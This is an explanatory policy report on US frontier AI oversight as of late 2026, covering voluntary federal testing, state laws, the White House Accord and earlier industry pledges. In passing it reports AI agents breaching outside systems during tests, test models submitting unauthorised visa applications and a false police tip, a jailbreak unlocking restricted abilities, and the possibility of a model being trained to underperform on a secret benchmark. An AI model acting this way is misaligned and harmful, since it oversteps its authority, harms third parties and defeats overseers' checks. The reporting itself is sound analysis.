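# Frontier AI Rules in the United States: Voluntary Federal Testing, State Laws and Their Gaps, and the Bills in Congress

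## How frontier models reach use, and who can make rules for them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build such models, and the same model can draft a contract, write software and search other people's software for security holes. As of December 2026, no federal statute in the United States requires a developer to test a frontier model, or to let anyone else test it, before its own staff or outsiders use it. Instead, there is a voluntary federal testing programme, a pledge that six companies signed with the President, and laws in California, New York and Illinois. How much each of these can achieve depends on who issued it and on the stage of a model's development or use at which it applies.

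### From training to release

Engineers train a model by running vast amounts of text, code and other data through a program that adjusts billions of internal numbers, the model's weights, until it predicts the data well. Further rounds of training make the model follow instructions and carry out longer tasks. Anyone with a copy of the weights has the model. Engineers measure training computation, the total arithmetic in all these rounds, in FLOP (one FLOP is one arithmetic operation). Lawmakers have come to rely on this measure because, before training starts, a company knows roughly how much computation it will use, but nobody knows what the model will be able to do.

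Testing happens during and after training. A pre-deployment test evaluates a model's dangerous abilities or behaviour before anyone puts it to use. Testers may measure whether the model can break into a computer, or they may red-team it, meaning they act as attackers and try to get it to produce harmful output.

The company can then use the model itself, which is called internal deployment. Its engineers may use it to write code or run experiments for months without the public knowing about it, and some models are never released. Release begins when the company makes the model available to anyone outside, often to a few selected partners first and the public later. For a public release, the company can offer the model as an online service and keep the weights, so that it can still change or withdraw the model. Alternatively, it can publish the weights, after which nobody can recall the copies.

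A legislature could attach a test to almost any of these steps. Before training there is no model to test, so a rule can only require notice or a plan for securing the weights. A test between training and internal deployment would cover every model, released or not, but it would be the hardest to write into law. Developers constantly try out unfinished versions, and the law would have to define when a trial becomes use. Early access for partners is easier to define because an outsider receives the model on a particular day. A test before public release is the most familiar idea, roughly how medicines are regulated, and if the company plans to publish the weights, it is the last chance to act on a bad result. After release, a rule can still require new tests whenever the company alters the model.

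These points can be months apart. Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 March, then gives it to its engineers on 15 March, to twenty partners on 1 June and to the public on 1 July. A rule that requires a test before public release could leave the engineers working with an untested model for 15 weeks. The voluntary federal testing framework under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before partners get it. Here, that access would start no earlier than 2 May, about seven weeks after the engineers began using the model. The order has no provision on internal use.

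### What a President can order

An executive order is a written directive from the President. No statute gives Presidents a general power to issue such orders. An order has legal effect only if it rests on the President's own powers under Article II of the Constitution or on a power that Congress has delegated (Richards, *Executive Orders*, Congressional Research Service, 2021).

The President can usually order federal agencies to act, because they work for him. Executive Order 14409 contains many such orders. It requires the cybersecurity agency CISA to issue binding directives for defending civilian government systems, the Director of the National Security Agency to decide which models are dangerous enough in cyber matters to count as "covered", and the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. But the President generally needs a statute to impose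 a new duty on private companies.

The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to seize most of the country's steel mills to keep them running through a threatened strike. The steel companies sued, and the Supreme Court held the order unconstitutional because neither an act of Congress nor the Constitution gave the President that power. Courts now mostly follow Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, under which a President's power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action and weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. Where Congress has been silent, there is a "zone of twilight" in which Jackson thought the result depends more on the press of events than on abstract theory.

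Congress has passed no statute on the testing of frontier models. The President's authority to order companies to hand over their models would therefore be uncertain at best, unless he could base the order on an older statute. One such statute is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which empowers the President to allocate materials and to require companies to put defence contracts first. President Trump used it in April 2020 to keep meat plants open during the pandemic. President Biden based his AI reporting duty on the same act, which Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) described as a national security law. Requiring companies to report is a fairly modest use of the act. It is much less certain that the act would support requiring them to submit to a government test or to wait for permission before release.

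In section 3(c) of Executive Order 14409, the President stated that the order's testing provisions should not be read to authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, an NPR report of 2 June 2026, concluded that any regulation would have to come from Congress. That is generally right, though the Biden order had shown that a President can impose some rules under an old statute.

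Executive orders are also easy to undo, because a later President can revoke one with a signature. Only Congress can make an order's contents last, by writing them into a statute.

### What states may regulate

States can make laws without a specific grant of power because they hold what the Supreme Court calls the police power. The federal government has no such general power. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023) describes the police power as a general power of governing that includes rules for public health, safety and welfare. Under this power, a state legislature can require an AI developer that does business in the state to publish its safety plans, report accidents or submit to audits, within the limits set by the Constitution and federal law.

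Preemption is when federal law, which the Constitution makes "the supreme Law of the Land", displaces state law. Congress can preempt state rules explicitly, or by implication when federal regulation covers a whole field or a state rule conflicts with federal law.

A President cannot cancel state AI laws on his own. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Attorney General to set up a task force to sue states over such laws. Mondaq's *Executive Order on AI Policy Sets Up Likely Litigations* pointed out that the order gave companies no immediate relief, because states can keep enforcing a law until a court blocks it.

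### From the Biden order to the 2026 elections

The federal government has placed a duty on frontier developers once. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Section 4.2 directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing, or planned to develop, large models with dangerous potential. The companies had to disclose their training plans, who owned the model weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests.

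Until the Secretary worked out a better definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Owners also had to report computing clusters with a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster at that threshold, running at full capacity, would perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days.

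This duty began at training, so it covered models that a company never meant to release. Until federal guidance on red-teaming existed, a company had to report the results of whatever tests it had chosen to run on listed dangers such as biological weapons. Section 4.2 did not make release depend on the results.

According to the Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024), developers complied with the compulsory reporting by notifying the department of their test results, training plans and clusters. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), that would have made the reports quarterly. Government testing of the models, however, was voluntary even under Biden. The AI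 Safety Institute, a new office in the Commerce Department, examined models before deployment under agreements with two developers, and by that autumn it had completed work on one model.

Executive Order 14110 lasted less than fifteen months. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, by signing the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which also revoked 77 other orders and memoranda. His stated reasons concerned diversity programmes, the border, climate policy and inflation; AI appears only in the title of Executive Order 14110. Three days later the White House issued *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The law firm Pillsbury read the new policy as a turn to minimal oversight and self-regulation by industry. In Congress, the House budget bill of 2025 would have stopped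 states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, but the moratorium did not become law. On 11 December 2025 the President tried instead to limit state AI laws by executive order, which the National Law Review's *The Politics of AI Regulation* (2026) lists as Executive Order 14365.

The testing office survived all this under a new name. In June 2025, the *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new name dropped the word "safety", but NIST (2025), the standards agency that houses the centre, still described it as industry's main contact in the government for testing commercial AI systems.

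The administration changed direction in the spring of 2026. In April Anthropic announced that it would limit the release of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because the model could find and exploit security holes in software. According to Prairie Public, the announcement alarmed officials in Washington and contributed to the White House's reversal. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* recalls that some officials began to talk publicly of an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that must approve medicines before companies may sell them.

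The final order was much weaker. A draft in May would have given the government up to 90 days to review an advanced model before release. The White House called off the signing, and the President said he worried that the order might make American companies lose their lead over China. On 2 June he signed a version that allowed 30 days. In a social media post quoted in King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, the White House insisted that it was not conducting oversight of AI models, since that would chill "free speech and innovation".

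The claim that Mythos led to the order is a journalist's reconstruction, and the order itself does not mention Anthropic. But its contents fit that account well. The order tells the National Security Agency to measure only cyber abilities, the ones for which Anthropic had held its model back. Biological weapons, which were prominent in the Biden order, are not part of the threshold. Lawyers were struck by the change of course. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with pre-deployment evaluation, and Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026) makes a similar point about a federal role in assessing advanced systems. That is a fair comparison with Trump's earlier orders, but the Commerce Department had been testing models by agreement since 2024.

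In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during tests. On 29 September six companies and the President signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge ("super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI). Voters elected a new Congress on 3 November. It convenes in January 2027, and any bill that the outgoing Congress has not passed by then will have to start again.

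### The main instruments

In late November 2026, Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, found that several bipartisan bills in Congress would require audits, incident reports or pre-deployment evaluations, but that none had become law. The table is current as of December 2026.

| Instrument | Date | Binding? | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (Biden) | 30 October 2023 | On agencies; on companies for reporting, through the Defense Production Act | No; President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 |
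| Executive Order 14365 (state AI laws) | 11 December 2025 | On agencies only | Yes; state laws stay enforceable unless a court blocks them |
| Executive Order 14409 (federal testing framework) | 2 June 2026 | On agencies; voluntary for companies | Yes |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | 29 September 2026 | No | A pledge, without legal force |
| SB 53 (California) | Effective January 2026 | Yes | Yes |
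| RAISE Act (New York) | Effective January 2027 | Yes | Not yet |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Annual audits from 2028 | Yes | Enacted; the audit duty has not begun |
| Federal frontier AI bills | Pending | Would be, if enacted | No |

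## The federal testing framework and what makes it voluntary

Most of Executive Order 14409 concerns the defence of government computers. Section 3 covers the testing of frontier models. This testing is legally voluntary, so a developer that declines breaks no law and faces no penalty under the order. But ten days after the President signed it, the Commerce Department used a different power to force two of Anthropic's models off the market. Since then, developers have had that example in mind whenever the government asks them for something.

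### What Section 3 provides

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to set up a secret test of cyber ability and a framework through which companies could submit their models.

Clause 3(a) requires the agencies to "develop and maintain" a classified benchmarking process, which is a standard way of measuring how capable a model is at hacking and related work. They must also choose the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The Director of the NSA decides whether a given model is above it, after consulting CISA, the National Cyber Director and the President's science adviser. The law firm Cooley, in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), took "maintain" to mean that the benchmark will presumably change as the most advanced models improve.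 If so, a model could gain or lose covered status without changing itself.

Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company may not know what the threshold is until it asks about a particular model. Cooley contrasts this with the European Union's AI Act, whose criteria for sorting AI systems by risk are public. There is a decent case for keeping the benchmark secret, because publishing the hacking trials would show foreign intelligence services which abilities worry the NSA, and a developer could train its model to do badly on them.

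The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, with no outside expert able to catch a mistake. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres do not depend on developers' money, and federal agencies would still make the final decision. However, adding an assessor would make the process longer, and the order gives the government little time.

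A designation imposes no duty on the developer, who could still release a model immediately after the NSA found that it was covered. The designation only determines which models the government would like to see, and clause 3(b) sets out the voluntary framework for showing them.

Under clause 3(b)(i), a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. Under clause 3(b)(ii), it can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before partners get it, so two days of access would also fit the text. The access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. These matter a great deal to a company whose main asset is a file of weights that a thief could copy. But if an official leaked something, the company could not sue the government under the order, because Section 5(c)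 creates no right enforceable against the government in court. The company would need another law or a contract for firm protection.

The abandoned draft of May 2026 had allowed 90 days for review, long enough that a model's successor could be out before the review ended. Anthropic, for example, announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and had launched its successor, Mythos 5, by 12 June, at most 72 days later. But in 90 days testers could also find a flaw, wait for the company to repair it and test the repair, whereas 30 days may allow only one round of testing.

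Clause 3(b)(iii) lets developers and the government choose together which trusted partners get early access, so that defenders can find and fix flaws in their software before attackers have an equally good tool. Section 2 of the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators that might receive covered models. Anthropic had already tried this in April through Project Glasswing, giving Mythos Preview to a group of companies it chose itself. Under the order, as Mondaq noted, the government helps decide both whether a model needs special treatment and who may have it first. The order has no criteria for who counts as trusted.

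Clause 3(c) bars officials from using Section 3 as a basis for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. It does not forbid licensing under other laws. Section 5(a) also preserves all powers that statutes have already given federal agencies, including the Commerce Department's power over exports.

### What starts the 30 days

The 30 days are counted back from the day the developer plans to release the model to "trusted partners", a date the developer chooses. Journalists often describe the window as the 30 days before public release, which can be a different period. If the company imagined earlier gives its model to partners on 1 June and to the public on 1 July, the government could get access from 2 May under the order but only from 1 June under the journalists' version, so partners would already have the model while the government was testing it. The order also sets no date to count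 back from when a developer releases straight to the public.

The order also sets no start date for the access period when a company uses a model only in-house, because its own engineers are not trusted partners and using the model for the company's research is not a release. The company may still ask the NSA about the model under clause 3(b)(i), but an answer that it is covered does not start an access period. A developer could therefore run a covered model on its own code and computers for a year without departing from the order, although some state laws address in-house use directly.

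### The unpublished framework

The framework itself might fill these gaps, but the White House has not published it. On 3 August 2026 an official announced that the agencies had finished it on time. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The benchmark and the threshold are classified, but the framework is not, as Constantin pointed out in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026), so secrecy law is not the reason the public cannot read it. The official told Axios that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

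The next day officials went through the document with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for so important a technology. On 10 September CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the text was still unpublished and that the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, had asked the White House to release it. No published version had come to light by 4 December. The White House has published comparable details about the Accord. After meeting the signatory companies on 3 December, it announced the dates they had agreed for their auditors and internal controls (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials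 met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

Public knowledge of the framework's contents comes from unnamed sources who were briefed on White House meetings and spoke to Axios. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Officials from several parts of the administration review the models jointly. Models under review are kept in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who accesses them.

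"Closed-source" here means that the developer keeps the weights to itself, so the framework doesn't cover models with published weights. The order has no such exception, since clause 3(a) applies to AI models in general. The exception also fits oddly with the order's purpose, because nobody can recall published weights, and testing before release would therefore be more useful for open models than for closed ones. The reason for the exception is most likely political. The administration wants American open models to spread, and Axios' sources say the framework explicitly leaves them unrestricted after release. But the government could still have asked to test open models before release without restricting them afterward.

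It is not known whether the framework mentions internal use, but two details in the Axios report are relevant. First, officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible rather than early versions, so the review would come after most internal use. Second, "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30 days, though Axios did not specify whose employees. If they are the developer's, the framework would interrupt internal use for up to a month. They are more probably the government's, because Axios next describes the rules on secure storage and access logs, and the order asks for protection against insider risk when the government holds a model.

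Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of individual reviews, or even disclose that a review took place, CBS News noted. When a new model is released, the public therefore cannot tell whether the NSA found nothing worrying, found something worrying but the company released the model anyway, or never received the model.

### Cyber ability only

The benchmark in clause 3(a) measures "advanced cyber capabilities", so Stanciuc, in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026), described the tests as cybersecurity assessments. The order would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but could guide a chemist through making a pathogen or a nerve agent, however dangerous it was. That danger is realistic, since Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had shut down several attempts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have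 led to biological weapons.

The order also does not address loss of control, the risk that a model acts against the wishes of the people running it. Benchmarks of ability don't measure what a model will do unasked, and some of the incidents of 2026 took hardly any skill, far less than a threshold for advanced hacking would require. One of Anthropic's test models submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website, 19 of them in August and one in May, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*.

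The phrase "national security risks" in the leaked definition could mean that the agencies have widened the scope since June, or it could equally be a loose description of the cyber threshold. There is no way to tell without the text.

### CAISI's agreements with developers

The Commerce Department's testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests models under separate agreements that can cover more than cyber ability. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the office in June 2025, he asked it to focus on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. In early May 2026, a month before the order, CAISI added Google, Microsoft and xAI to its partners. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the new administration's priorities, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House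 pivots toward safety* (2026). The agreements provide for evaluations before deployment, but they are memoranda of understanding, which are normally statements of intent that either side can abandon.

Executive Order 14409 does not mention CAISI. Section 3 includes the Commerce Department only as one of the bodies that the lead agencies must consult, through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency. The government therefore has at least two channels for examining a new model. The NSA leads one, which the order limits to cyber ability, and CAISI, a civilian office with a wider brief, runs the other. How they divide the work in practice is not public.

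The civilian office, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is struggling. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (8 November 2026) reported that it had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent head. A director lost the job within days of starting in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and members of Congress began asking why in August.

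Two former officials told AP anonymously that the centre's staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften findings to please the industry. Others think the centre might gain money and influence from being closer to the President. Both could be right, and because the centre no longer publishes, outsiders would have trouble noticing softened findings. AP compared the centre with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and uses it to set binding standards.

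### Reviews so far

The government began reviewing new models before the agencies completed the framework around 1 August 2026, so those early reviews were not done under it. The government worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6's public launch on 9 July, and on 21 July Google announced that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before its release, as Forlini reported.

The best-known submission since then is OpenAI's Astra. In early September Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, told Axios that OpenAI had submitted the model for review, and he called the process "productive". Altman spoke of working closely with "the safety institutes" in the United States, Britain and elsewhere, which sounds more like CAISI than the NSA. He may have meant a review under the framework, under CAISI's agreement with OpenAI, or both. This is the company's account of its own conduct,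 and it is not known how long the government had the model, what it tested, what it found, or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

Still, the episode shows that a leading developer saw advantages in taking part, or at least in being known to have taken part. OpenAI could legally have released Astra without showing it to anyone in the federal government.

### Pressure outside the framework

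In March 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The government generally reserves the label for firms with ties to foreign adversaries and had reportedly never before publicly applied it to an American company, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026), which drew on reports by larger outlets. Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts. A federal judge paused it with a preliminary injunction, but on 8 April an appeals court in Washington, D.C. refused to suspend it in a narrower case. The main suit was still pending in July.

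The Pentagon's label showed every developer that the administration was willing to use national security powers against an American AI company with which it was in dispute. The label came three months before the order, so it is not evidence of what happens to a company that declines a test.

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 is a much more relevant case. Fable 5 was a version of Anthropic's Mythos model with extra safeguards that made it suitable for the public. Mythos 5, which was better at hacking, was available only to vetted users. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026, ten days after the President signed the order, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive barring foreign nationals from accessing either model without an export licence. Export controls are meant to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign powers, but they can also apply to foreigners inside the United States,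 so the directive covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, called the directive the first known use of export controls of this kind.

The cause was a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. According to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), Amazon had found one that the government believed gave Fable 5 the abilities of Mythos. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reported that officials feared foreign military intelligence could obtain the models. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only minor security flaws, which other public models could also find. It also complained, in its *Statement on the US government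 directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. Outsiders cannot determine who was right, because neither the evidence nor the eventual repairs are public.

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), and about 100 organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure regained access. On 30 June, after 18 days, the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July. Lutnick said the department lifted the controls because Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). He reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement.

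Lutnick wrote publicly that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Licensing authorities give approval, and clause 3(c) disclaims any licensing authority. The two don't formally conflict, because the department acted under export law, which Section 5(a) had left unchanged. It is also fair to describe the suspension as an emergency response to a particular flaw in a model already on the market, which is very different from requiring permission for every new release. In practice, though, Anthropic could not offer its best public model until a Cabinet secretary was satisfied. Dealing with a single jailbreak took 18 days, more than half the time the order allows for reviewing an entire model.

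The same month, the White House asked OpenAI, without a legal order, to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed and began the restricted launch in late June, while Fable 5 was still offline. Neither Gold nor CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* mentioned any threat, though the White House may not have needed one after what had just happened to a competitor. OpenAI was openly uncomfortable with the process and hoped it would not become "the long-term default". Altman added that he did not mind extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers". Clause 3(b)(iii) provides for something similar, except that the developer also has a say.

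Both companies objected to the way the government had acted more than to the idea of oversight. Defensemirror.com's *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026) reported that Anthropic thought the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a process set by statute. OpenAI has since called for mandatory tests. Both companies have a commercial reason to favor a statute, since it would tell a developer in advance what it must submit, how long the review may last and where it can appeal. In June 2026 developers had none of that, and Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) called the result an "ad hoc regulatory environment".

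The administration went further on 9 October, shortly after Anthropic told officials about the visa applications and other unauthorised actions by its models. In response, the Super Intelligence Force, the President's new task force on AI, issued a statement that AI companies had to notify those affected by such incidents and repair the fault. It called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) first reported this. According to Aydogan, the statement specified no penalties and no means of enforcement. A press statement cannot by itself create a legal duty for private companies, so a developer that ignored this one would break the law only if an existing statute already required the report. The developer would also risk action by the Commerce Department, which had shown in June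 that it could quickly find a statute to use.

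## The White House Accord and the record of voluntary promises

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord covers more dangers than the federal testing framework and applies earlier in a model's life, but it has even less legal backing. Trump called it "morally binding", but the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* pointed out that it creates no legal duty or penalty and that no federal agency supervises compliance.

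The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the accord, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies had made similar promises to the Biden White House in 2023.

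### The four layers

The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the accord almost in full. The accord's first layer is a set of "robust internal controls" that each company uses to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their developers intend) "during training and deployment". The monitoring should cover areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the controls should also ensure that models do not hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways. The first layer therefore covers biological and chemical weapons and some forms of loss of control, all of which fall outside the cyber threshold in Executive Order 14409.

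The controls apply during training, well before release. The imaginary company that finished training on 1 March and released its model on 1 July should have been monitoring it all along, but the government's access under the executive order could not have started before 2 May. However, the Accord doesn't specify a test, a pass mark or a deadline. Suppose the monitoring showed in February that the model could help someone make a nerve agent. The Accord calls for the company to fix such issues, but the company decides what counts as a fix. It could train the model to refuse questions about nerve agents and release it on schedule, without showing anyone how easily a user could get round the refusals.

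The signatories also left "deployment" undefined. A company could argue that it means release, which would exclude the months when only its own engineers use a finished model. A reading that includes internal use seems to me closer to the ordinary meaning of the word, but nobody is responsible for deciding which is correct.

The other three layers check the controls. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that faults get fixed. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" then assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". An independent board committee receives reports from both and makes sure the company deals with the problems.

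An audit of controls checks whether they operate as intended, which is different from testing a model. If a company designs its monitoring to examine one conversation in a million, and it does, the monitoring is operating as intended, however much it misses. An auditor could also find the monitoring excellent even if it kept producing alarming results. The Accord does not require the company to publish the auditor's findings or send them to the government.

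The accord's signatories wrote that they "believe each company should implement" the four layers. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator at CFIUS, the federal committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, argued that a government lawyer would strike "believe" and "should" from a CFIUS agreement because nobody can show that a company has broken a promise worded that way. The word "will" appears only where the companies promise to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

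That criticism is a little too strong. The signatories wrote in the closing lines, also quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". In ordinary English that is a promise, though a vague one with no deadline.

### The dates set in December

The White House gave some dates on 3 December 2026, after members of the Super Intelligence Force met the signatories. SpaceX attended in place of xAI. The table is based on CNA's report of the White House statement.

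| Step | Date | Wording | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | "Agreed" (the report's paraphrase) | Firm commitment |
| Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | 31 December 2026 | "Agreed" (the report's paraphrase) | Firm commitment, but only to announce a process |
| Have minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 | "Committed" | Firm commitment |
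| Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | "Will aim" | Aim |

The commitments are "firm" only in their wording, since a company that missed every date would face no penalty under the Accord. But the dates do make failure easier to see. On 1 January anyone can ask Meta or Nvidia to name its auditor, which would have been pointless in October.

The companies are due to hire auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for the controls, so an auditor may start work without definite standards to audit against. The committee's first meeting is planned for the same deadline as the standards and could take place before an auditor has finished any work. The statement, as CNA reported it, gives no date for a first audit report. It is also unclear whether "minimum internal standards" means one minimum for all six companies or a separate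 one for each.

### What companies did with the 2023 commitments

The Accord's closest predecessor is the eight voluntary commitments the Biden White House secured in 2023. Seven companies signed that July and eight more in September. Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). The companies promised, among other things, to have their models red-teamed, protect unreleased model weights, share information about risks and report publicly on what their systems could do. O'Brien and Miller reported at the time that independent experts were to do part of the security testing. The commitments stayed in place when President Trump revoked the Biden order in 2025, but the White House had never set up a way to monitor them.

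Two years after the first signatures, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to find out what the 16 companies had done. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company used outside red-teamers, and looked for evidence in each company's own publications up to 31 December 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

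The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%, while Apple scored lowest at 13%. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. The study included five of the six companies behind the Accord, and those five averaged 71%. The sixth, xAI, has no score because it had not signed in 2023.

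The companies scored lowest on securing model weights, but the paper gives two averages for this area, 17% in the abstract and 23% in the results. The difference comes from Palantir, which the text lists among eleven companies that scored zero but the detailed tables give full marks. Either way, most of the companies had published nothing that satisfied the researchers about how they prevent model theft.

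Some of the indicators closely resemble parts of the Accord. All five Accord companies in the study had documented red-teaming by outsiders, which is encouraging for the third layer. The precedent for the second layer is less promising. In 2023 the companies promised to empower their trust and safety teams, and the Accord's signatories promised in 2026 to "empower an internal team" to check the controls. Wang and colleagues looked for evidence that each of the 16 companies had given its safety team adequate resources or real authority, and found it only at Google and at Inflection, a smaller AI company.

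A low score does not prove that a company broke its commitments. Only one of the eight required public reporting, so a company may have scored zero for work it did but did not disclose. Companies have a good reason not to disclose how they secure model weights, because a detailed description would help a thief.

Other scores are too generous. Companies that made no audio or image models got full marks for watermarking AI-generated audio and images, the commitment with the highest average score. The study also cannot show that the pledges changed anyone's behaviour. For example, every company reported its models' capabilities, but companies like to advertise those anyway.

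The study therefore measures how much of its promise each company could publicly show it had kept within eighteen months of making it, which is what an outsider needs to know. The average was about half. Wang and colleagues concluded that future commitments should be precise, fit the companies that sign them, and include a way for the public to verify them. The Accord is somewhat better targeted than its predecessor, because most of its signatories build frontier models. But it is less precise, and although it adds an auditor, the public may never see the auditor's findings.

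### A withdrawn promise to pause, and the pauses of 2026

Anthropic made one of the industry's best-known promises without White House involvement. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework first published in 2023, the company promised to pause the development of more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. A rewritten version without that pledge took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

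A serious argument for the change is that if a careful company stops alone while its competitors carry on, less careful companies may soon have the most capable models. But the new condition makes a pause most likely when a company has a long lead and can lose some time without falling behind. The promise no longer applies when the race is close, which is when every company is most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic could also make the change without outside approval, as any company can with a promise made only to itself and the public.

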